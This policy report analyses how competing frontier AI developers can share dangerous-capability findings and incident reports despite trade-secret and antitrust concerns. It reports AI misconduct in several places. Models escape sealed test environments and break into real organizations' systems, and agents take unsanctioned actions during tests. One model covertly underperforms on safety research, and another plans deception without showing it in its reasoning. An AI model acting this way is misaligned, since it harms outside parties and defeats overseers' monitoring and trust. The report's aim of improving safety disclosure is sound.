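# How rival AI developers can share dangerous capability findings without sharing competitive secrets

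## What do rival developers need to tell each other, and why do they hold back?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, and they guard their methods. They also test their models for dangerous abilities. Occasionally a test reveals a problem that rivals should know about, because those with similar models probably have it too or soon will. In 2023 several frontier developers promised the White House to work toward sharing information on "dangerous or emergent capabilities", according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

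Warning a rival about a dangerous capability can give away trade secrets, help the rival catch up or invite an antitrust suit. Five main approaches could make these warnings safer to share. Clean teams are walled-off groups that see rivals' sensitive data and release only cleared summaries. Trusted intermediaries receive confidential reports and decide, under agreed rules, what to pass on. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a practice from software security in which the finder of a flaw tells the affected makers privately before publishing. Standing bodies for sharing incidents already exist in aviation and cybersecurity. Cryptographic methods let labs compare results without revealing them.

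One developer's warning can lead another to find incidents it had missed, as happened in the summer of 2026. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organizations. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed. Meta has reported similar behavior by its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

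OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown software flaw, while Anthropic's had used an internet connection that a misconfiguration had left open. Anthropic could find its own problem without OpenAI's technical details, as long as it knew that a model could get out of a test that everybody believed was sealed.

### The terms

A capability finding is evidence that a model can do something that could cause large-scale harm, such as coaching a beginner through laboratory work that used to take a trained virologist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) gives as examples offensive cyberattacks, model autonomy and the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Forum, or FMF, is the non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety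 information.

An evaluation result is the outcome of a structured test together with the test conditions. For example, a model might solve 64 out of 100 tasks with a search tool, three attempts at each task and no safety filters. The conditions matter because of elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. The same model can do badly with a plain prompt and well with better tools, so a low score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Labs often switch off safeguards for the same reason. Anthropic ran its cybersecurity tests without the usual misuse filters to measure what the underlying model could do.

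A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had one in late July 2026. During a routine cyber test, its agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) took what AISI's *Incident Report* calls unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes the technical paper's count of 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two challenges. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some near misses will fall below the threshold for formal reporting to a government, and it considers voluntary channels better for those. Rivals may never hear of such an event unless the lab volunteers it.

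In US law, a trade secret is roughly information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A recipe for mixing training data is a typical example. Competitively sensitive information is broader and includes any facts about a firm's plans, costs, products or methods that would change how a rival competes. For example, a competitor who knew a planned release date could bring its own launch forward. Antitrust lawyers worry about this broader category, and Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of an antitrust suit may deter labs from cooperating on safety.

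### Two test cases

Two invented cases make it possible to try every mechanism on the same material.

In the evaluation case, Lab A has an unreleased model that solves 38 of 100 tasks on the lab's standard test of whether a model can help with biological weapons. That is well below 60, the score at which Lab A's rules require stronger safeguards. An engineer then changes the elicitation by giving the model a search tool and having it check and redo its drafts. The change costs about $2,000 in computing and raises the score to 64. Lab B, a competitor, plans to release a model of similar strength in six weeks. That model passed a similar test using the old elicitation.

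Lab A wants to hide that the new model exists, how good it is and when it will come out. It also wants to keep its elicitation method secret, because the method may well improve the model at ordinary scientific work that customers pay for. And it may not want a written record that it knew its model was dangerous.

In the incident case, Lab A has an agent try to break into a practice network built by a contractor. The network should be cut off from the internet, but the contractor has left a connection open. The agent finds it, guesses a weak password and logs in to a real company's server. A monitor stops the agent after eleven minutes, before it has copied or damaged anything. The contractor also builds practice networks for other labs.

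Lab A has different secrets to protect in this case. It wants to hide its own carelessness, its possible liability for unauthorized access, the layout of its test systems, and the name of the company, whose server still has a weak password. Withholding the company's name is legitimate. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organizations Claude affected, along with some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

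### The layers of a finding

A lab does not have to choose between telling everything and telling nothing, because a finding comes apart into layers.

| Layer | Does Lab B need it in the evaluation case? | Does Lab B need it in the incident case? | Does it help Lab B compete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a danger exists | Yes, as a reason to test again | Yes, as a reason to search its records | Somewhat, if nobody knew it was possible |
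| Which threshold was crossed | Yes, to judge the urgency | Partly: how far the agent got | Little |
| The score | Hardly | There is none | Yes: it shows the strength of an unreleased model |
| The elicitation method | Yes: the old test misses the danger | Partly: what the agent was told, which filters were off | Yes, often a great deal |
| Which model | Hardly | Hardly | Yes: it hints at release plans |
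| What caused it | Only to change its own training | Yes: the open link | Training details, very much; a network fault, hardly |
| What reduced it | Yes | Yes | A filter, little; a training method, more |

Published policies divide the information in a similar way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's list of what it may tell governments about a dangerous model: the model's relevant characteristics, the evaluation's design and results, and the plans for mitigation. The developer says it "may also consider" telling other organizations, and the review marks it down for such wording. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a proposal for government AI safety institutes, instead sorts information by how much trust sharing it requires. Some goes to partner institutes by default, some is decided case by case, and some requires a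 strong relationship first, because sharing it could leak capabilities or damage relations with industry.

In the incident case, the layers useful to Lab B are mostly not the commercially valuable ones. Lab B needs to hear about the open link and the contractor, and neither would help it build a better product. Anthropic was able to publish both the causes of its own incidents and the remedies. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names the misconfigured test environment and two faults in the models' behavior (motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task), and describes changes the company had made.

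The evaluation case is harder, because the elicitation method is both something the other lab needs to know and a competitive secret. Suppose Lab A shares only the threshold and the score. Lab B repeats its old test, gets a low number again and concludes that its own model is safe. The warning has then done some harm, because Lab B now has two reassuring results instead of one. To make the warning useful, Lab A has to reveal something about the search tool and the self-checking, which it would like to keep secret.

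Even the top layer can be worth money. A lab that doesn't know whether a line of research will pay off has to hedge, but it can commit its spending once it learns that a competitor's model already has the capability. When OpenAI published its first findings on the Hugging Face breach, it said it wanted to "help calibrate on what models are now capable of", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It was addressing defenders, but rival researchers could read the findings too. It is hard to say how much time such news saves a competitor. It probably doesn't save much for labs that are months apart and run similar tests anyway, and leaking the elicitation method seems more serious.

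### Five tests for a mechanism

Five standards serve to judge each way of passing a warning.

- Usefulness to the recipient: can Lab B's safety team do anything with the message? "Some model somewhere is dangerous" fails. "Repeat your biology test with a search tool and self-checking" passes.
- Secrecy: what can Lab B, a go-between or a thief learn beyond the warning itself? Guesswork counts. With so few labs at the frontier, leaving the sender's name off a report may not hide much.
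- Speed: in the evaluation case Lab B has six weeks. In the incident case another lab may be using the contractor's network tonight.
- Checkability: can Lab B tell that the warning is true without taking Lab A's word for it? A false alarm could delay a competitor's launch, so Lab B has reason to be suspicious.
- Legal protection: does the law shield Lab A from antitrust claims, from lawsuits and from regulators who might use the report against it?

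### Why it pays to keep quiet

Suppose four labs have one finding each. Sharing a finding spares each of the other three labs $3 million in harm, but costs the lab that shares it $5 million in lost lead, staff time and legal exposure. Lab A's result then depends on how many of the others share.

| Other labs that share | Lab A shares | Lab A only listens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 3 |
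| 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |

Each lab gains 4 if all four share and nothing if none do. But in every row of the table, Lab A does better by 5 if it listens without sharing. The other labs face the same payoffs, so all four keep quiet.

The arithmetic follows an example in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016), which treats the exchange of security information as a prisoner's dilemma among many firms. If there are N firms, and each gains G from every other firm that shares but loses L by sharing itself, then all of them prefer everyone sharing to no one sharing whenever G > L/(N − 1). That condition holds here, since 3 > 1.67. The temptation to stay silent is L whether or not the condition holds, because a silent firm always avoids that loss.

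Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, also concluded that firms would not share information, but for a subtler reason. Their model assumes that disclosure costs a firm nothing and deliberately leaves out any profit a firm might make from a competitor's breach. Each of two firms chooses how much to spend on security, x, and what portion of its security work to share, θ. Firm 1 wants to minimize its expected loss plus its spending, P(x₁, θ₂x₂)·L₁ + x₁, where P is the probability of a breach and L₁ is what a breach would cost. Firm 2's security work helps firm 1 only to the extent that firm 2 shares it.

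In their simplest version, a dollar of the partner's shared work protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own. If each firm would spend 10 alone, two firms that each share half their work can spend 6.67 apiece and be just as safe, because each gets 3.33 from the other. If firm 1 then stops sharing but still receives firm 2's work, firm 2 has to go back to spending 10. Half of that work still reaches firm 1, which cuts its own spending to 5. Firm 1 has saved 1.67 and made firm 2 spend 3.33 more. Firm 2 can reason the same way, and once both stop sharing, both spend 10 again.

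Gordon and colleagues prove that if information sharing could be enforced at no cost, it would lower every firm's total expected costs. It would not always make the firms safer. In one of their numerical examples, a firm that receives information cuts its own security spending so much that its risk of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%.

The 2003 model probably applies less well to AI than the plain table does. It depends on the recipient relaxing once the information arrives, but OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic more work in July 2026, as warnings about unfamiliar dangers tend to do. Frontier developers more likely hold back because disclosure can directly harm them through lost reputation, a lower share price and lost customers. Gordon and colleagues set these harms aside, while Naghizadeh and Liu put them at the center. Anthropic still published three incidents that the organizations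 it reached had not noticed, so the prospect of harm does not always prevent disclosure.

### What changes the payoffs

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) analyzes when competing labs will invest in safety, and the condition it gives for cooperation also fits sharing findings. A lab cooperates if p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d, where p is the chance that the other lab cooperates, and the lab's payoff is a if both cooperate, b if it alone does, c if only the other does, and d if neither does. Cooperation is therefore more likely when labs trust each other more (higher p), gain more from cooperating together (higher a), lose less by cooperating alone (higher b), gain less by exploiting the other's cooperation (lower c), or do worse when neither cooperates (lower d).

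Trust makes no difference with the values in the table above, although it is what people suggest first. If we treat the other three labs as a bloc, then a = 4, b = −5, c = 9 and d = 0, and the left side is 5 less than the right whatever the value of p. Something else has to change before trust can matter.

Repeated dealing might give labs a reason to share. If the four labs meet repeatedly and one betrayal ends the sharing for good, each lab compares a payoff of 4 in every round with 9 once and nothing afterwards. It keeps sharing if it values the next round at more than five-ninths of the present one. This assumes the others would notice a betrayal, but silence is hard to notice, since nobody outside Lab A knows that its engineer ran the second test. Naghizadeh and Liu show that sufficiently patient firms can sustain sharing even though monitoring will always be imperfect, provided that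 a body rates the quality of members' reports or a platform lets members tell each other whom they suspect of holding back. In AI, patience may be harder to secure than monitoring. Askell and colleagues observe that very rapid progress makes the contest more like a single round. A lab that expects to be far ahead next year has little reason to care whether its rivals still talk to it.

Shared blame gives Lab A a more immediate reason to warn its rivals, because it doesn't depend on reciprocity. Suppose Lab A would lose 300 from a disaster at any lab, through public anger and emergency legislation, and its warning makes a disaster two percentage points less likely. The warning then saves Lab A 6 on average, more than the 5 it loses by sending it, so Lab A should send it even if no one ever reciprocates. The result changes if Lab A expects to gain Lab B's customers after an accident, which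 Naghizadeh and Liu also list as a motive for concealment.

Fear of regulation can encourage companies to cooperate, but it can also discourage them from sharing. Industries sometimes police themselves to keep the government out, and Askell and colleagues compare two that tried. The nuclear operators' institute in the United States, which inspects plants and spreads good practice, has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, perhaps because it has an agreement with a regulator that can impose real sanctions. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear penalties, liability or a competitive loss. It asks that taking part in a sharing forum not by itself trigger a duty to report to the authorities. The Forum speaks for the companies that would have to report, but the incentive it describes is real. In the incident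 case, a rule that made Lab A's eleven minutes evidence against it would give Lab A a reason not to tell Lab B about the contractor.

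## What do frontier developers already tell each other?

Frontier developers have one standing private channel for safety warnings, which the six members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed on in March 2025. They also publish a lot, and occasionally two or three of them work together directly. Almost everything outsiders know about the dangerous findings of 2026 comes from published work. Developers may share much more through the private channel, but the Forum reveals little about what they share there.

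### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The Forum launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build a secure channel, and its members signed an agreement twenty months later. Experts and lawyers from the member firms spent about a year of that time deciding what to cover and setting up legal protections, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In the meantime, the Forum passed on lessons from work its members were publishing anyway. It helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models.

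The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. Jailbreaks and poisoned training data are examples.
- Threats are attempts to get unauthorized access to a model or to manipulate it, including clues about who is behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

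A firm that receives information may use it only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses in its May 2026 brief, including improving evaluations, strengthening safeguards, planning for incidents and fixing the firm's own systems. The firm may also generate training data from a warning if the purpose is to close a known safety gap.

In the evaluation case, Lab A could send its elicitation method to Lab B as a capability of concern. Lab B would be allowed to use the method to repeat its biology test but not to improve its product. These terms cover most of what Lab A wants to protect, but Lab A would struggle to catch a violation. The method is an idea (give the model a search tool and make it check its drafts), and people who have read it can't forget it. If Lab B's next model were better at chemistry, Lab A couldn't know whether Lab B had misused the method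 or had thought of it independently.

Lab A also doesn't have to send anything, because the agreement is voluntary. Companies' own policies are barely more binding, and at least one developer has said only that it may consider warning others.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, says members have shared information of all three kinds. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, none of which is a capability finding. The Forum has also used the agreement to write guidance on dual-use prompts (questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask) and to build datasets for testing how models respond to them. In May, the Forum added that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member firms.

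Outsiders can't check any of this, because the Forum has not published the agreement's text, the number of warnings members have sent, or any penalty for misusing or withholding a warning. Members may well have shared something like Lab A's evaluation result through the channel, but the public record doesn't show it. Jailbreaks are much easier to share, because they often work on several companies' models and reveal little about how any of them was built.

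Only Forum members can take part, which leaves out Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with other frontier companies, and in May it still described this as future work.

Developers outside the Forum are not far behind. At a June hearing, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, estimated that foreign models take four to six months to match leading American ones, down from 12 to 18 (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). At that pace, a dangerous capability that a Forum member finds in January will probably exist outside the Forum by the summer. Some outside developers also release their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone can download the model and strip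 out its safeguards.

Those developers could benefit from a warning at least as much as members could. But members have reasons not to warn them, especially if the warning has to include an elicitation method. In his written statement to the same hearing, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole asks for clear guidance on what firms may share under export control law as well as antitrust law.

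### Near misses and the authorities

The Forum's May brief separates three activities that people often lump together. The incident case shows the difference.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | All the time | After an event that meets set criteria | As soon as someone notices the event |
| Who is involved | Developers, researchers and governments, in all directions | The developer, which notifies a government body | The developer's own teams and whoever is affected |
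| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Oversight | Containing and repairing the damage |
| In the incident case | Lab A tells other labs about the contractor's open link | Lab A notifies the authorities, if the law requires it | Lab A stops the agent, gets the link closed and warns the server's owner |

The Frontier Model Forum works only on the first of these. Its slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, state that the Forum is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

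The Forum prefers voluntary channels for near misses partly because, if companies had to report every anomaly, the authorities would struggle to find the serious ones. Tight deadlines would make this worse, since firms would have to write their reports before anyone knew the cause. Another reason to prefer voluntary channels, which the Forum doesn't stress, is that mandatory reports normally go only to the government, so Lab B would learn nothing from Lab A's report unless an official passed it on.

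A voluntary channel can only do this job if it covers near misses, and it isn't obvious that the Forum's own agreement does. The open link in the incident case was a fault in a contractor's network, but the agreement's category of vulnerabilities covers flaws in models. The event wasn't a threat either, because nobody was attacking Lab A's model. Lab A could perhaps report it as a capability of concern, since that category includes model autonomy and offensive cyberattacks, and mention the contractor as background. The rules on use are less of a problem, because they let Lab B look for security gaps in its own systems. A lawyer at Lab A could probably justify either sending the warning or withholding it.

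### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their results that August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) reports OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models that ran ChatGPT at the time.

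Neither company needed much special access, though both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which paying developers also use. It ran its existing tests with few changes and compared the results with those of its own models.

| What OpenAI tested | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | It hid a password in the model's instructions and tried to talk the model into revealing it | Both Claude models and o3 got a perfect score |
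| Resisting jailbreaks | It asked 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations | The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions | It asked about people and obscure facts, without web access | The Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer and made more errors |
| Scheming (lying, cheating or deliberately underperforming) | It ran 13 scenarios 100 times each | There was almost no difference between the two companies' models |

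The jailbreak result shows how easily a score can mislead a rival, because someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that Claude was less safe than OpenAI's models. OpenAI's staff read a large sample of the failures and concluded that most of the apparent gap came from errors by the automatic grader. The grader had sometimes marked a model as failing when the model had tactfully steered the request toward something harmless, and it made this mistake more often with the Claude models than with OpenAI's.

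The scheming result has a different weakness. OpenAI had designed nearly all the scenarios to catch scheming by its own smaller reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer), so the scenarios may have missed behavior specific to Claude. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions because each company knew its own models much better than the other's.

OpenAI noticed that Claude Opus 4 often planned to deceive without using any language of lying in its written reasoning, a pattern that scores alone wouldn't have revealed. When o3 planned to deceive, it usually said so, which makes the deception easier for a monitor to spot. This difference is useful to know for a company that relies on reading its model's reasoning.

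Anthropic found none of OpenAI's models seriously misaligned and judged o3 the most robust, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to go along with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs, among other things. OpenAI replied that these weaknesses generally matched what it was already working on. Before the findings came out, it had also launched GPT-5, which it said did better on several of them. The exercise therefore seems to have mostly confirmed problems OpenAI already knew about, although OpenAI valued Anthropic's tests in areas it had not thought to cover, such as whistleblowing.

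Neither company had to reveal much that was secret, because the models tested were already on sale. The tests also covered propensities, meaning what models tend to do, while Lab A's problem concerns what a model can do with enough help.

The same arrangement could still help in the evaluation case, though a different lab would bear the risk. Suppose Lab B let Lab A run the improved biology test on Lab B's model before release. Lab B would learn that its model was dangerous without relying on Lab A's word, and Lab A would not have to discuss its own model. But Lab B would be showing an unreleased product to a competitor six weeks before launch. Lab A would also give up some secrets. If Lab B hosted the model, it could read Lab A's prompts and work out much of the elicitation method.

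Neither company appears to have published a second round.

### Cooperation against distillation

Forum members cooperate more easily against a common adversary, such as a company that distills their models without permission. Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. It has many legitimate uses, but a company can also use it to copy a competitor's model cheaply, by asking that model millions of questions and collecting the answers. The copy can inherit the original's abilities without its safeguards, so Meserole treats unauthorized distillation as a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

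Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, summarizes what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have disclosed about such campaigns. The most detailed account came from Anthropic, which traced more than 16 million interactions, made through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. That is roughly 670 interactions per account, which a keen programmer could reach in a few weeks. The pattern is visible only across many accounts, and a campaign spread over several companies' models is even harder for any one company to detect.

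OpenAI has confirmed that it shares information about distillation through the Forum, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*. Members have much better incentives to share here than in either test case. A member that describes a suspicious group of accounts reveals an outsider's conduct and almost nothing about its own products, and every member wants the copying to stop. In prisoner's dilemma terms, a member loses little by sharing and gains a lot when others share, though it can still save itself the trouble by only listening.

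Even so, the members have been cautious. Meserole told the House subcommittee in June that antitrust law had forced the Forum to take "a fairly conservative approach" to any conversation about identifying distillation. He said "We have not had a conversation" about how to counter it. Identifying distillation means comparing signs of an attack, but countering it could mean competitors agreeing on which customers to turn away, which would understandably make a lawyer nervous. Meserole wrote in his testimony that greater clarity on distillation "would be especially valuable".

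Three months later, OpenAI sounded much more relaxed. On September 15, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Two senators had meanwhile proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for such sharing. Later that month, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) covered reports that the three companies planned their own standards body.

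Lehane and Meserole don't necessarily disagree, since Lehane was talking about safety in general and Meserole about a subject where joint action could affect who can buy a product. But if a group of companies with a common adversary and excellent lawyers has not discussed countermeasures, Lab A can hardly count on its own lawyers to approve a quick call to Lab B.

### How the findings of 2026 became known

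Anthropic shared one capability finding with other companies by giving them access to the model. In the spring of 2026, it judged that its Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. According to lawmakers at the June hearing, Anthropic alerted the government and gave about 50 large companies access so that they could repair their systems first. Anthropic also published test results. Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking ability, according to Meserole's written testimony.

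This also warned rivals, but only because Anthropic was willing to reveal that the model existed and how strong it was. Lab A wants to hide both. Early access also works better for software flaws than for biological risks. A company that receives a hacking model can use it to fix its own code, but access to a model that can help with biological weapons offers no similar fix.

With incidents the main channel has been the public announcement. The table compares four that became known between July and October 2026.

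| Incident | Delay | How the news got out | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | At least weeks from the first warning signs | A public statement by OpenAI on July 21 | That the models escaped an isolated test by using an unknown software flaw |
| Claude models break into outside organizations' systems during tests | About three months from the earliest incident to its discovery | A public report by Anthropic | The causes and the remedies |
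| Agents go beyond the limits of a test at the UK's AI Security Institute | Nine days from the start of the test to a notice to OpenAI | A private notice, then public reports | The number of events and how many involved OpenAI's model |
| Claude models take unintended actions on real websites | About two months in one case | A public report by Anthropic on October 9 | What the models did, with the affected organizations' names left out |

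Most of the delay in Anthropic's first set of incidents came before anyone at Anthropic knew about them, and a sharing agreement can't make a lab report something it hasn't noticed. Still, Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. If OpenAI had described them to its rivals at the time, Anthropic might have searched its records weeks earlier. OpenAI may have sent a private warning that nobody acted on, but Anthropic began its search two days after the public announcement, which suggests that the announcement prompted it.

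The quickest notice came from an outside tester. According to OpenAI's review of third-party cyber evaluations, the UK institute began its test on July 25 and told OpenAI on August 3 that some models had gone beyond the permitted scope. Two of the 19 events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another lab, which OpenAI did not name. Because the institute was testing both companies' models in the same environment, it could see a problem common to both, which neither company could have seen without the other's records.

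Nine days is still a long time to wait to hear about an incident, and two months is far too long. In July a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A rival with the same weakness in its own tests would have waited at least as long to learn of the incident.

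Unlike the Forum's private channel, public reports reach SpaceXAI and Moonshot AI as well as the six members, and outsiders can question them. But attackers read them too, so a company has to leave out details that could help someone repeat the event. It may also hold the report back until it has finished investigating, talked to the organizations affected and asked its lawyers. Lab A could privately send its rivals two sentences about the contractor long before it was ready to publish anything.

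On November 4, OpenAI published a finding closer to the evaluation case. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), it reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. The company had not found the exact cause, but it reported that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

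Any lab that uses its own models for safety research would want to know this, because the same fault could be spoiling its work without anyone noticing. The report also gave rivals a way to check, by giving a model matching tasks under both descriptions and comparing the results. OpenAI lost little by revealing that method, because it exposes a fault but doesn't make a model better at its job. Lab A's search tool and self-checking expose faults and also improve the model.

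## Does antitrust law forbid rivals to share safety findings?

No US antitrust rule forbids one lab from warning another that a model is dangerous. The legal risk comes from what else the warning contains and what the labs agree to do afterwards. Lab A takes little legal risk by telling Lab B that an old biology test misses a danger, but the two labs may break the law if they agree to postpone their launches, even if the delay makes everybody safer.

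### How courts judge exchanges between competitors

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal per se, which means that courts accept no justification for them. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses.

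Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. If Lab B reads a warning and decides for its own reasons to postpone its launch, it has not made an agreement.

An exchange of information between competitors can be evidence of a secret price-fixing deal, or it can be illegal in its own right because it weakens competition. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had asked each other what they last charged particular customers. They had not agreed on a price, but together they shipped about 90% of the boxes made in the southeastern United States, and their boxes were much alike. The Supreme Court concluded that the exchange kept prices from falling as far as they otherwise would have, and ruled it illegal.

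Nine years later, in *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Court said that exchanging information is not illegal per se, because it can make markets work better. Whether an exchange is legal depends on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The defendants, who made plasterboard, had phoned each other to check prices and said they did so to comply with a separate law on price discrimination. The Court refused to exempt the calls on that ground.

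*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) gives the fullest list of what courts consider when competitors exchange information. An employee accused 14 oil companies of holding down salaries by comparing detailed pay data through a consultant. A federal appeals court let her case proceed under the rule of reason. The court regarded exchanges as more suspicious when the data were current rather than old, about particular companies rather than broad averages, and private rather than published. It also considered how much of the market the companies controlled.

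Most of these points count against Lab A's warning. Only a few companies compete at the frontier. The warning has to be current to be useful, it concerns a single company's model, and Lab A doesn't want to publish it. Until 2023, the federal antitrust agencies offered a safety zone for surveys in health care, which lawyers in other industries also used as a guide. The data had to be more than three months old and come from at least five companies, none of which supplied more than a quarter of it. Lab A's warning couldn't have met those conditions, because it shares only one finding and Lab B launches in six weeks.

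But the warning's subject matter makes it less risky, and that probably matters more. Companies that know each other's prices and salaries can avoid competing on them. It is hard to see how knowing that a search tool brings out a model's dangerous biology skills would let Lab B charge customers more. Lab A could still create an antitrust risk by adding that its own rules now require stronger safeguards. Lab B could then guess that Lab A's launch would be delayed, and take its time over its own next improvement.

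The table applies these principles to the evaluation case. The ratings are estimates, since courts have decided few cases about purely technical warnings.

| What happens | Antitrust risk under current law |
|---|---|
| Lab A says that the old biology test misses a danger | Low |
| Lab A describes the search tool and the self-checking | Low, although Lab A gives up a trade secret |
| Lab A mentions when its own model will come out | Moderate: the date helps Lab B plan how hard to compete |
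| Lab A asks whether Lab B will still launch in six weeks | High: the question could look like the start of a bargain |
| The labs agree that both will wait | Very high: a court might treat the agreement as illegal per se |
| Lab B reads the warning and decides alone to wait | Low |

A lawyer can approve a written message in advance, but on a phone call people tend to talk about the topics in the middle rows. Merging companies face a similar problem before a deal closes, and often use clean teams to manage it. Using an intermediary doesn't remove the legal risk, because competitors who coordinate through one can still be liable under a hub-and-spoke theory.

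### Why safety is a weak defense

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and so endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the claim was true. It held that Congress had chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act, so defendants who think competition is itself harmful must take that argument to Congress and can't use it in court to justify a restraint.

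The ruling is a much bigger problem for an agreement to delay a launch than for a warning. Lab A can argue that exchanging test methods improves both labs' products and leaves them free to compete, which is an ordinary defense under the rule of reason. If two labs agree to wait because competition was pushing them to launch too early, they are making the same argument that the court rejected when the engineers made it.

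The Justice Department has challenged an agreement about the pace of technology before. In 1969 it accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled that year, and the settlement barred them from exchanging confidential technical information about such equipment. Exchanging technical information therefore has little legal protection when it is part of a plan to go slower. AI labs, unlike the carmakers, would be delaying a danger rather than a safety improvement, but after the engineers' case it is doubtful that this difference would help them much in court.

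### From cyber threats to AI

Companies once had the same worries about warning each other of cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, issued a joint statement to reassure them. The agencies wrote that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", as quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They reasoned that information about cyber threats is usually technical and reveals little about prices or business plans, which is also true of the useful parts of Lab A's warning.

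The statement only described how the two agencies meant to enforce the law, so customers and states could still sue. Twenty months later Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging certain cybersecurity information for a cybersecurity purpose. The Act may not have changed much about what was legal, as Just Security concedes, but it made the legality of sharing far more certain.

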